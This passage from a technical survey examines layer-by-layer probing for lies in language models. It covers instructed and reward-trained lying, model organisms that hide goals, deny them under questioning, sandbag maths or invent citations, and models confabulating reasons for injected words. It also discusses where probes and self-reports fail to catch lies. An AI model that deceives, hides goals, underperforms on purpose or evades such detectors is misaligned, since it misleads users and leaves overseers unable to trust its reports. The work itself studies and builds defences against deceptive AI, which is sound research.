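
We can solve this for $z$ if $CW_Ux=0$ only when $x=0$. Suppose $CW_Ux=0$ for some $x$. Then $W_Ux$ gives every token the same score. If the all-ones vector lies outside the column space of $W_U$, that shared score must be zero, so $W_Ux=0$. If $W_U$ also has full column rank, it follows that $x=0$. Under these two conditions,

$$z=(C\,W_U)^{+}\log p$$

with $^+$ denoting the pseudoinverse. The normalized final vector is thus a linear function of the log-probabilities. A linear probe $w\cdot z+b$ is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, with weights that add up to zero, plus a constant. It can read nothing that the full output distribution lacks, and neither can a nonlinear probe.

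In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues use the same fact to recover the final vector, up to a linear map, from the log-probabilities of about as many tokens as the vector has dimensions. An inverter that used these compressed outputs did about as well as one that used the whole distribution. They picked about a hundred more tokens than the minimum, probably because some tokens' rows in the unembedding are nearly linearly dependent.

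If the rank conditions fail, the final vector has a direction that affects no probability, and a probe could find information there that the output doesn't show. If they nearly fail, that direction affects the probabilities only slightly, so recovering the information from the output would take extremely precise probabilities. A probe on the vector before normalization can also read its length, which normalization removes.

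For a same-answer pair, the derivation means that if both halves have identical output distributions, nothing can separate their normalized final vectors. But the halves can agree on the top token, and even on its exact probability, while other tokens' probabilities differ. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with these unembedding rows:

- "No" is $(2,0)$.
- "Yes" is $(-1,1)$.
- "Well" is $(-1,-1)$.

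Let the liar's final vector be $(1,0.2)$ and the honest model's $(1,-0.2)$. The logits for "No", "Yes" and "Well" are $2$, $-0.8$ and $-1.2$ for the liar, and $2$, $-1.2$ and $-0.8$ for the honest model. Both give "No" a probability of about 0.908. The log-odds of "Yes" over "Well" are $+0.4$ for the liar and $-0.4$ for the honest model, which is twice the vector's second coordinate. A linear probe on that coordinate separates the two perfectly, even though both models give the same answer with the same confidence.

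Real examples vary for reasons unrelated to lying, such as the wording of the question. Suppose the second coordinate is $+\varepsilon$ for lies and $-\varepsilon$ for honest answers, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between a random lie's score and a random honest answer's score then has mean $2\varepsilon$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

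where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The table shows what happens as the gap shrinks.

| Second coordinate | Log-odds of "Yes" over "Well" | AUROC without noise | AUROC with $\sigma=0.1$ | After rounding to the nearest 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | ±0.4 | 1.0 | 0.998 | Still distinct |
| ±0.02 | ±0.04 | 1.0 | 0.61 | Identical |
| ±0.002 | ±0.004 | 1.0 | 0.51 | Identical |

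Without noise or rounding, a probe works no matter how small the gap is. Noise makes a gap of ±0.02 of little use, although the average final vectors still differ. More training data would help find the right direction, but no probe could do better than these figures on a single answer.

When a late probe does work, it may not be reading the reason. In the toy case it detects that "Yes" was the runner-up, which could be a trace of the truth that the liar held back. It could equally be the doubt of an honest model that nearly said "Yes". *Conditional probing* offers a way to check whether an earlier layer adds anything. One trains a probe on a baseline $B$ joined to the vector $\phi$, trains another on $B$ joined to zeros, and compares their performance:

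$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0])$$

If $B$ is the normalized final vector and $\phi$ comes from a middle layer, a positive difference means that a linear probe can extract information from the middle layer that it can't extract from the output distribution.

### Why information need not fall steadily with depth

It is tempting to picture the layers as a chain in which each one can only lose what the previous one held. This is true of all positions taken together but not of a single position, because attention brings in content from elsewhere. Let $R$ be the reason, $h_{\ell,t}$ the vector after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $I$ the mutual information. Then

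$$I(R;h_{\ell+1,t})\le I(R;h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t})$$

The right-hand side covers every position up to $t$, so the vector at $t$ can gain information about $R$ from one layer to the next. After the last attention module, the remaining operations act on each position separately, so the vector can't gain any more information about $R$.

If the prompt determines $R$ and von Strauss's layerwise result holds, the last token's vector contains all the Shannon information about $R$ once attention has processed the prompt, so only usable information can rise or fall after that. These changes follow no single pattern. Zhao and colleagues recovered the most text from Llama 3.1 8B at layers 10 to 15 of 32, but the most words from Gemma 7B at layer 26 of 28. Hahami and colleagues' injections, described earlier, became easier to locate at the answer position between layers 4 and 20 because attention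 had carried the information there.

A probe's failure at one depth and position therefore doesn't show that probes would fail elsewhere. The loss of the previous token in Kim's transformer is also limited evidence about what happens to a reason, because a reason may reach the answer position later and in another form.

### What remains after the answer

After the model has produced its "No", later tokens can still read what the middle layers held, through the key-value cache. Leaving out position encodings, layer $\ell$ stores

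$$k_{\ell,t}=W_K\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1,t}),\qquad v_{\ell,t}=W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1,t})$$

where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices for that layer. These matrices usually shrink the vector, so one layer's entries may omit part of it. A later token also has to attend to the right position to retrieve anything.

Prompt recovery offers some evidence that later tokens retrieve more of the context. Nazir and colleagues recovered 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly from the output probabilities of a single step, 41% from 16 steps, and 51% from 64 steps. They suggest that some parts of the prompt may become recoverable only later in the reply. Those parts must have reached the later positions through the cache, although some of the gain could come from replies that repeat the prompt's wording.

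A model that answers a question about its previous reply might use the cached states, or it might reread the text and infer what it probably meant. An ordinary conversation can't show which it did, because the text and the weights together determine the cache. To find out, researchers have to change the cached states while leaving the text alone.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier. They injected a concept only during the first exchange, so the model's reports of it in the second exchange had to draw on the cache.

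In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested more directly how models answer a question about a previous output. Lindsey asked Claude models to name a word that a sentence brought to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the reply. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for that word at positions before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. The text was identical in both cases, so the model's answer depended on its earlier internal states. In Claude Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest for injections a little past the middle of the network.

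The experiment concerns an intended word, not a motive. The injection may also have made "bread" seem to fit the context, without the model checking any record of its intention. Either way, content from middle layers influenced the model after it had finished its reply. This is why some detectors add a follow-up question and read the model's state at that point. The invented reasons also show that a model can use an earlier state and still give a false account of why it answered as it did.

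## What the model holds true versus what it will say, layer by layer

When a model gives the answer it has worked out to be right, a probe trained to predict the truth could instead be predicting the model's answer. To separate what the model holds true from what it will say at each layer, researchers need cases where the two differ. They have created such cases by fine-tuning models to make mistakes, telling them to lie and, more recently, rewarding them for lying. These experiments concern the facts behind an answer, which are only part of the reason for a lie, though they are closer to a reason than the identity of the previous token is.

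### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did the best-known early study of this kind, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned a copy of each of eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another set, Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not".

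At every layer, Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the right answer from Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts the right answer is also the one the model will give, so only Bob's prompts show which of the two a probe has picked up. They scored each probe by how much of the gap between a poor reader and a good one it closed:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

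The floor is a final-layer probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts.

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It reads the model's state twice, once with each possible answer appended to the question. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

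These figures come from the earliest layer at which a probe performed nearly its best on Alice's prompts. The choice of layer matters because transfer from Alice's prompts to Bob's changes with depth. Early layers gave little signal of any kind. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still tracked the truth on Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes tracked Bob's wrong answer instead.

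But the later layers still encoded the truth. When Mallen and colleagues trained a final-layer probe on the right answers in Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Bob's errors are not simple reversals of the truth, so the probe could not have done this just by reading the upcoming answer and flipping it. Depth mainly changed the direction that a probe learned from Alice's prompts.

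Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of wrong answers. For each question, they collected the probe's log-odds at every layer, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the results for Alice's easy questions, and flagged questions far from that distribution. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Some of this separation may come from the name in the prompt, because the detector still scored between 0.69 and 0.90 on three question sets where the models answered Bob and Alice in much the same way.

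The quirky models are small by today's standards, and they have no evident reason to mislead Bob. They may work out both answers for every prompt and use the name in the prompt to choose between them. Consistent with this, probes trained on Bob's answers did not switch to the correct answers when tested on Alice's prompts. Later studies used chat models that lie because they are instructed to or rewarded for it.

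### Where an instructed lie takes shape

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked the 80-layer Llama 2 70B Chat whether simple statements were true or false. It could answer more than 95% correctly when instructed to be honest, and it often answered less than 5% correctly under the best lying instructions. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have worked out the right answers to avoid them.

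Up to about layer 23 (29% depth), many truth probes trained on the outputs of individual attention heads in honest runs also worked on lying runs, with accuracy of up to 90%. In later layers, many probes' accuracy on lying runs fell as low as 10%, which means they usually classified true statements as false and false statements as true.

Campbell and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the lie begins. They copied attention-head outputs from honest runs into lying runs, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Within those layers, only 46 heads mattered, fewer than 1% of the model's total. Patching just those heads gave 83% correct answers on the topic used to select them, and 40% to 72% on five other topics.

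However, the honest run had processed the same statement, so the copied outputs could have carried the right answer itself rather than a general disposition to be honest. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, largely avoided this problem by averaging each head's output over many lying runs and inserting the averages into honest runs. Those lying runs included both true and false statements, so the averages should carry the effect of the instruction but no particular answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change towards lying, while the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

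*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) examined the same model and found that much of the computation happens before the answer position. A chat prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. When the model had to lie about the capital of Australia, the logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at these tokens. The readout at a formatting token switched to the next formatting token only at the last layer.

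Huan and colleagues traced how the lie forms by setting parts of the network to zero. The formatting tokens picked up the subject of the question around layer 10 and the request for a lie around layers 11 and 12. The final position read the result around layer 13. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads cut lying to the model's usual error rate on such questions. Zeroing is weaker evidence than patching because it puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. But they didn't see the same reliance on formatting tokens when the model told the truth.

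These heads may not be specific to lying. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched single heads in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The heads that mattered for lying overlapped with those that mattered for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. Across heads, the effects on the two behaviours correlated at 0.49 to 0.93.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used probes at each layer to predict the instructed "True" or "False" from the last position before the reply, under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and near layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, and on simple statements the probes could still read the answer in later layers. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which represent a vector as a small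 number of active features from a large dictionary. In Llama, the features active under deceptive and honest instructions differed most between layers 10 and 16. The features active under neutral and honest instructions were nearly the same across all layers.

At layer 14 or 21, the probe may be reading the truth, the planned answer or a mixture of both. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, and under the deceptive one the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth. A probe that reads the truth and reverses it would do as well as one that reads the planned answer. The models also didn't always follow the instruction. When told to deceive, Gemma still gave the correct answer on 44% of negated statements.

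The studies of Llama 3.1 8B together place the main change between about 30% and 50% depth, and it comes slightly earlier in Llama 2 70B. An instructed lie therefore forms far earlier than the output-aligned layers.

### Why a truth probe can turn upside down

Campbell and colleagues found that honest and lying probes point in opposite directions in the later layers, and Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. In each condition, Yang and colleagues subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. The honest and lying directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, then perpendicular, and almost opposite by the later layers. They describe this as a rotation, in which the model retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction.

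But the same pattern can appear without any change to how the model represents the truth. Suppose the vector has two perpendicular components:

$$h=t\,a+o\,b$$

Here $t$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $o$ is $+1$ if the model is about to answer "True" and $-1$ if it is about to answer "False". In honest runs $o=t$, so the difference between the averages is $2(a+b)$. In lying runs $o=-t$, and the difference is $2(a-b)$. The cosine between the two directions is

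$$\cos=\frac{\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2}{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2}$$

The truth component $a$ stays the same while the answer component $b$ grows. The cosine is 1 before $b$ appears, 0 when $b$ is as long as $a$, and $-0.8$ when $b$ is three times as long.

Let $a$ be the direction for what the model holds true and $b$ the direction for what it will say. A simple probe trained on honest runs points along $a+b$. On a lying run its score is $t(\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2)$, where the sign of $t$ is the correct answer, so the score has the wrong sign when $b$ is longer than $a$. This matches what Mallen and colleagues saw in the later layers of their models. A probe trained on honest and lying runs together can learn $a$ alone and classify every case correctly.

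In a true reversal, the vector would simply be $t\,a$ in honest runs and $-t\,a$ in lying runs, and no linear probe could read the truth in both without being told which was which. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an experiment that can distinguish the two cases. The system prompt states a secret bit, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival before asking for it. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answered in a letter code that changed on every trial, so the letter alone revealed nothing about the bit.

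The trained model lied to rivals on every trial in the evaluation. A final-layer probe for the bit, trained only on ally trials, had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 at the same layer. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, and Jayabahu calls this complete overlap of labels "perfect aliasing". On rival trials they are opposites, so for any probe trained on allies,

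$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}}=1-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A truth score of 0.006 is therefore equivalent to a score of 0.994 for predicting the prescribed answer, and it does not show whether the model still represents the truth.

The ally-trained probe read rivals' trials correctly at earlier layers, but its readings were inverted at later ones. The probe trained on both allies' and rivals' trials reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there through the last layer. It could not have computed the bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone, because the bit is the exclusive-or of those two, which no linear probe can compute from them. In this game, then, the truth remains a separate component, as in the two-component example.

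The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, which could explain some of its advantage. More importantly, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be reading a retained copy. When Jayabahu made Gemma infer the bit from a comparison of two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24 of 42. That is better evidence that the probe reads a fact the model computed, but in those runs the model lied to rivals only part of the time.

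It is also unclear whether the model still uses the fact once it has prepared a lie. When Jayabahu added the direction found by the better probe to the residual stream of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful at the strengths tested.

A perfect score on honest examples doesn't show what a probe reads. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes, one trained on one system prompt and the other on a second. Both correctly classified every held-out ally trial under the second prompt, but on the rival trials under that prompt, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

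Even when a probe reads a model early in its reply, it can be unclear whether the probe has found what the model holds true or what it will say. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write a few lines of working before giving a verdict. They measured its preference at each token as the log-odds of the two possible verdicts, computed from the model's own probabilities. In their main tests, the preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. On one task the model was right only 84% of the time, and its settled preference matched its eventual answer even when that answer was wrong. A probe that predicts this preference would seem to read the model's belief early, but it would track only what the model will say.

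One way around the problem is to read the vectors at the tokens of each answer option instead of at the answer position, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) does. The paper scores the options along the average difference between the vectors for correct options and those for distractors. This contrasts options within one question rather than a "True" and a "False" that the model is about to produce.

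### Does a probe add anything to the model's own answer?

Much of the interest in truth probes rests on the idea that models encode more information than their outputs reveal. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues reported that vectors at the answer's tokens encode whether the answer is true, though probes for one kind of skill didn't carry over to others. Later papers differ on how much of this information is missing from the output.

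Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it had not seen in training. The signal was weak in the first few layers, levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16 (57% depth), and did not fall in the later layers.

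At first sight this is a striking case of hidden knowledge. But the output held most of it too. Villuri and colleagues computed the answer margin, which is the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO":

$$m=(w_{\text{YES}}-w_{\text{NO}})\cdot z$$

where $z$ is the normalized final vector and each $w$ is a row of the unembedding. The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887, because it was usually higher for valid conclusions. It was also positive on every trial, and its average lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The model ranked the conclusions fairly well and then applied a threshold that let everything through. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, and shifted the average margin almost exactly to zero.

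In larger models, the probe added even less. At 8 billion parameters, the margin scored 0.980 and the probe 0.989. Part of the probe's score came from conclusions that sounded wrong regardless of the premises. For Qwen3-0.6B, a probe without access to the premises still scored 0.817. When the false conclusions rearranged the roles in a true one, this probe fell to 0.592, while the probe with access to the premises scored 0.915. So the model does compute something about validity, but less than the 0.964 score suggests.

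The lack of a drop in the late layers is unsurprising, because validity still affects the gap between "YES" and "NO", so the final vector has to contain information about it.

Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to diagnose why a model's answers are uninformative:

| Diagnosis | Probe | Answer margin | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUROC | High AUROC | A different threshold |
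| Concealed | High AUROC | Near 0.5 | Access to internal vectors |
| Absent | Low AUROC | Low AUROC | Neither of these |

Qwen3-0.6B is mostly a case of miscalibration. On long mazes, where it had to track a position over four to six moves, the probe scored 0.581 and the margin 0.538, so there was almost nothing for the probe to recover. On short mazes the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587, so some concealment is possible there.

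The choice of baseline matters in other work too. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers to 50 questions and used it to choose answers to new ones. This usually worked best around 65% to 70% of the way through the model's layers. On a set of school science questions, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 48% to 80%. The 48% baseline came from scoring each option by the average log-probability of its words, without showing the model the other options. This can be a poor measure of what a model would answer because, as Villuri and colleagues note, a correct answer can score badly when other wordings compete with it.

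Armstrong and colleagues saw their largest gains on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted to TruthfulQA raised accuracy on that benchmark by 38 to 45 percentage points, while one fitted to the science questions raised it by only 5 to 13. The large gains may depend on something particular to TruthfulQA's correct answers, such as more cautious wording, rather than on a general record of what the model holds true. The direction also didn't help when it was used to choose among answers the model wrote itself. On trivia questions, choosing from five such answers gave 35.3% correct, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the difference in format between these answers and the ones they used to fit the direction.

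Other comparisons found smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added internal vectors to a detector that already used output-side information. AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.004 on a task where the detector was already near its ceiling, and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) found that on standard tests, probes on a model's own vectors predicted its correctness no better than probes on other models' vectors, so such probes may be detecting which questions are hard.

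When models write their answers freely, the text itself can reveal an error. Villuri and colleagues found that a baseline using ten text features, such as length and completeness, beat the probes on Qwen3-4B by 12 to 13 points of AUROC. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could spot without examining the model's activations.

Most of these tests concern ordinary mistakes, in which the model may hold no true belief that contradicts its answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's decision to refuse or make something up from the correctness of its answer. The model has to encode the decision, because its vectors produce it, but it doesn't have to encode correctness, which also depends on the world. In that study, internal vectors improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the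 best baseline built from the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also found that one class of false answers has vectors that largely overlap with those of true answers.

A lie differs from a mistake in that the model works out the right answer and gives another. Suppose a detector is given equal numbers of honest answers and lies to true-or-false questions, and can read only the answer margin. An honest model has a high margin for true statements and a low one for false statements, and a lying model has the reverse, so the margin's AUROC as a truth detector over the whole set is 0.5. A probe that reads the separate truth component would score 1.0, as Jayabahu's did on rival trials after training on both kinds.

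This is the purest form of the concealed case, and moving the threshold can't help. The comparisons with the model's own output hardly apply to it, because in most of their tests higher-scoring answers are still more likely to be right. They do show that a probe's high AUROC isn't evidence of concealment until someone has compared it with the model's own logits.

Jayabahu's probe also needed labelled lies to train on, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. And it reads only the fact contradicted by the answer. Two models can represent the same fact and give the same false answer for different reasons, so a truth probe cannot recover the aim behind a lie, even if it works at every layer.

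## Honest and deceptive routes to the same answer

A model that reads the same text twice computes the same vectors both times, apart from rounding. An honest and a deceptive route to the same answer can therefore differ only if something else differs, such as the prompt, the weights, or a change a researcher makes inside the network. This makes every same-answer experiment a little ambiguous, because a probe may detect whatever the researchers changed rather than the lie.

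### The same sentence under two instructions

The simplest design keeps the reply fixed and changes the instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on pairs of transcripts in which the assistant gives the same factual statement. The system prompt asks for honesty in one transcript and dishonesty in the other. The researchers insert the statement instead of letting the model write it. A logistic regression then predicts which prompt was used from each token of the reply except the last five. The probe therefore reads the model partway through the statement, for example at "The blue whale is the", before the words that make it true or false.

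*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a similar pair token by token. Only the persona in the system prompt differs, so any difference in score between matching tokens must come from context that attention brought in.

These probes can succeed by recognizing an instruction to lie, which a developer could read in the prompt. A lie is harder to detect when training has put the reason for it into the model's weights.

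### Two models, one denial

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this harder case with the Bird Labs model described earlier. They use probes to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false. They don't try to detect an intention to deceive, or statements that are true but misleading.

They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, in nearly all of which the text itself settles whether the last reply is false. Most consist of a chat followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", with "Yes" or "No" as the reply. All four combinations occur:

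| Assistant's first answer | Reply to the follow-up question | The reply is |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "Yes" | True |
| Truthful | "No" | False |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | False |
| Deceptive | "No" | True |

The label is the exclusive-or of the first answer and the reply, like the secret bit in Jayabahu's game. Neither one reveals the label by itself, and a linear probe can't compute it from the two separately. Yet linear probes that each read a single layer of Qwen3.5-397B had an average AUROC of 0.925 on held-out transcripts, which suggests that the model itself computes whether the reply is false.

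In the main same-answer test, two model organisms deny that they promote Bird Labs, and only one of them is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts would have the same structure. They applied the axial probe, a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the last exchange and is their most expressive probe. It separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

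The two routes therefore don't have to become indistinguishable. The probe's training data contained no denials from these organisms, so it can't have learned which of them lies. But the organisms have different weights, and that alone might shift their scores. For most of their tests, the researchers use a contrast score that removes part of this problem:

$$c=s(\text{“Yes.”})-s(\text{“No.”})$$

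Here $s$ is the probe's score for the transcript with the given reply to "Did you respond truthfully?". If an organism's weights raise both scores by the same amount, the shift cancels, but the effect of stretching the whole scale does not.

### One model, two kinds of customer

A better control keeps the weights fixed too. The Bird Labs model pursues its goal only with enterprise users, and training kept it close to the original model for free-tier users. On held-out questions about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users 158 times out of 159 and to free-tier users 0 times out of 159. It denied having the goal in every valid interrogation under both tiers. The same denial is therefore a lie when told to an enterprise user but true when told to a free-tier user, and the two system prompts differ only in the line that names the user's tier.

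Within each tier, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared denials of the Bird Labs goal with true denials of other organisms' goals. Under the enterprise tier, the AUROC was 0.997, and the probe flagged 94% of the lies at a cut-off where it flagged 2% of the true denials. Under the free tier, the AUROC was 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of the Bird Labs denials.

Only one of the four combinations of tier and question contains lies, and it is the only one the probe flagged often. This rules out two shortcuts. A probe that reacted to the word "enterprise" would also have flagged the true denials in the enterprise tier, and a probe that reacted to questions about Bird Labs would also have flagged the free-tier denials.

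The paper gives no AUROC for comparing the two tiers' Bird Labs denials, but we can calculate a lower bound if both percentages refer to the same cut-off. A random enterprise denial then scores above the cut-off with probability 0.94, and a random free-tier denial scores below it with probability 0.98. The enterprise denial, which is the lie, therefore scores higher in at least $0.94\times0.98\approx0.92$ of pairs, so the AUROC is at least 0.92.

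In one such pair, the user asks whether the model is supposed to mention a particular company when giving infrastructure advice. The model answers no under both tiers. The lie scored +7.50. The true denial scored −14.34, near the middle of the range for true denials of other goals.

The free-tier AUROC would be 0.5 if the probe scored those denials the same as other true ones. The excess over 0.5 may come from the topic of the questions, or from a weak trace of the goal in the weights that is present in this tier too. The free-tier denials also did not go through the filter that removed doubtful cases from the enterprise set.

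### The model's own answer to the follow-up question

The other seven organisms come from the UK AI Security Institute, and all eight are versions of Qwen3.6-27B. For each one, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared lies about its own goal with true denials of the others' goals. They also computed a "self-report" score without a probe, by asking the organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and taking the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes". The table gives AUROCs, and its last column is for conversations that first show the organism carrying out the hidden behaviour.

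| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe | Self-report | Axial probe, after an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise users | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Flatters users who seem to be Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Favours itself when comparing assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
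| Assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Underperforms on maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

Without an example, the probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Its median was 0.908, compared with 0.913 for the self-report. An average of linear probes at six layers did almost as well, with a median of 0.90, so detecting the signal does not require a complicated probe.

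If each reply is a single token, the self-report score is the answer margin described earlier with "Yes" and "No" swapped, so it is a linear probe on the last layer whose weights did not need to be fitted. Its median of 0.913 shows that the difference between a lie and a true denial can survive to the output at this position. This is consistent with the training argument, because the follow-up question makes truthfulness relevant to the next token, whereas it may have been irrelevant when the model produced the original "No".

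An organism can have a high self-report AUROC without ever confessing, because it could answer "Yes" every time and still give "Yes" a slightly lower probability after a lie. Villuri and colleagues would class this as a badly placed threshold, not concealment.

Although their medians are similar, the two methods also perform very differently on some organisms. At a cut-off that flags at most 2% of true denials, the probe caught 42% of the flatterer's lies and the self-report caught 7%. For the organism that assumes the user is a woman, the probe caught 48% and the self-report caught 74%. The median was about 40% for both methods, so each missed most of a typical organism's lies at that cut-off.

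The probes also did better than the self-report in a separate test on politically sensitive questions, which models developed in China sometimes answer falsely without any researcher having trained them to. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, every probe scored at least 0.98 and the self-report at most 0.96. However, the true and false answers in this test are worded differently, so it is not a same-answer test.

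The probe did worst on the organism that underperforms on maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when a conversation contains no maths. In support, they note that the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 after an example of the behaviour. They also used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's vectors, and it too did worst on this organism.

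Neither point is conclusive. The oracle still scored 0.80 and the self-report 0.72, so the vectors held some information that the probe missed. Once the conversation contains an example, the text itself is evidence that the denial is false, and the probe may then be detecting a mismatch between the denial and what the organism has just done.

### An answer taken from an answer key

In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues established what the model believed before pressuring it. They kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered with the same letter in all ten runs. They then added a line claiming that the answer key marked a certain letter as correct. In the honest case, that letter matched the model's usual answer. In the deceptive case, it was a different letter, and the model argued for it without mentioning the key.

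In a follow-up question, the researchers asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, and inserted "Yes." as its reply. This reply is true in the honest case and false in the deceptive one. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and the self-report both had a near-perfect AUROC. With a threshold fixed in advance on other honest transcripts, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies in these and three other large models, and flagged at most 7% of the honest cases. The simpler probes that read a single token at the end of the reply caught at most 42% of the lies.

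The weights, the question and the final "Yes" are the same in both cases, but the model argued for a different letter in each. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the model had argued for an answer it believes is wrong, without detecting why it did so. The test is good evidence that the model distinguishes a true "Yes" from a false one, but weaker evidence that a probe can read the reason for its first answer.

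It is also unclear whether the first answer was deceptive. In one transcript, the model reasoned that the prompt implied it should accept the key for the sake of the exercise. A model that treats the key as an instruction may give an answer it believes is wrong without trying to deceive anyone.

The probes worked better on two of the model families, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3, when the researchers kept the written reasoning in the transcript. But that reasoning mentioned the key in at least 98% of deceptive cases and only 60% to 74% of honest ones, so the probes may have detected only the mention.

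### Why an earlier study found probes ineffective

Four months earlier, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with the same seven kinds of organism, which they had created. They trained 13 organisms on two Qwen models and tested three detectors that use vectors or output probabilities:

- The instruction-pair probe learns from factual statements after honest or dishonest system prompts, much like the probes described above.
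- The did-you-lie probe reads a single layer at the token where the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.

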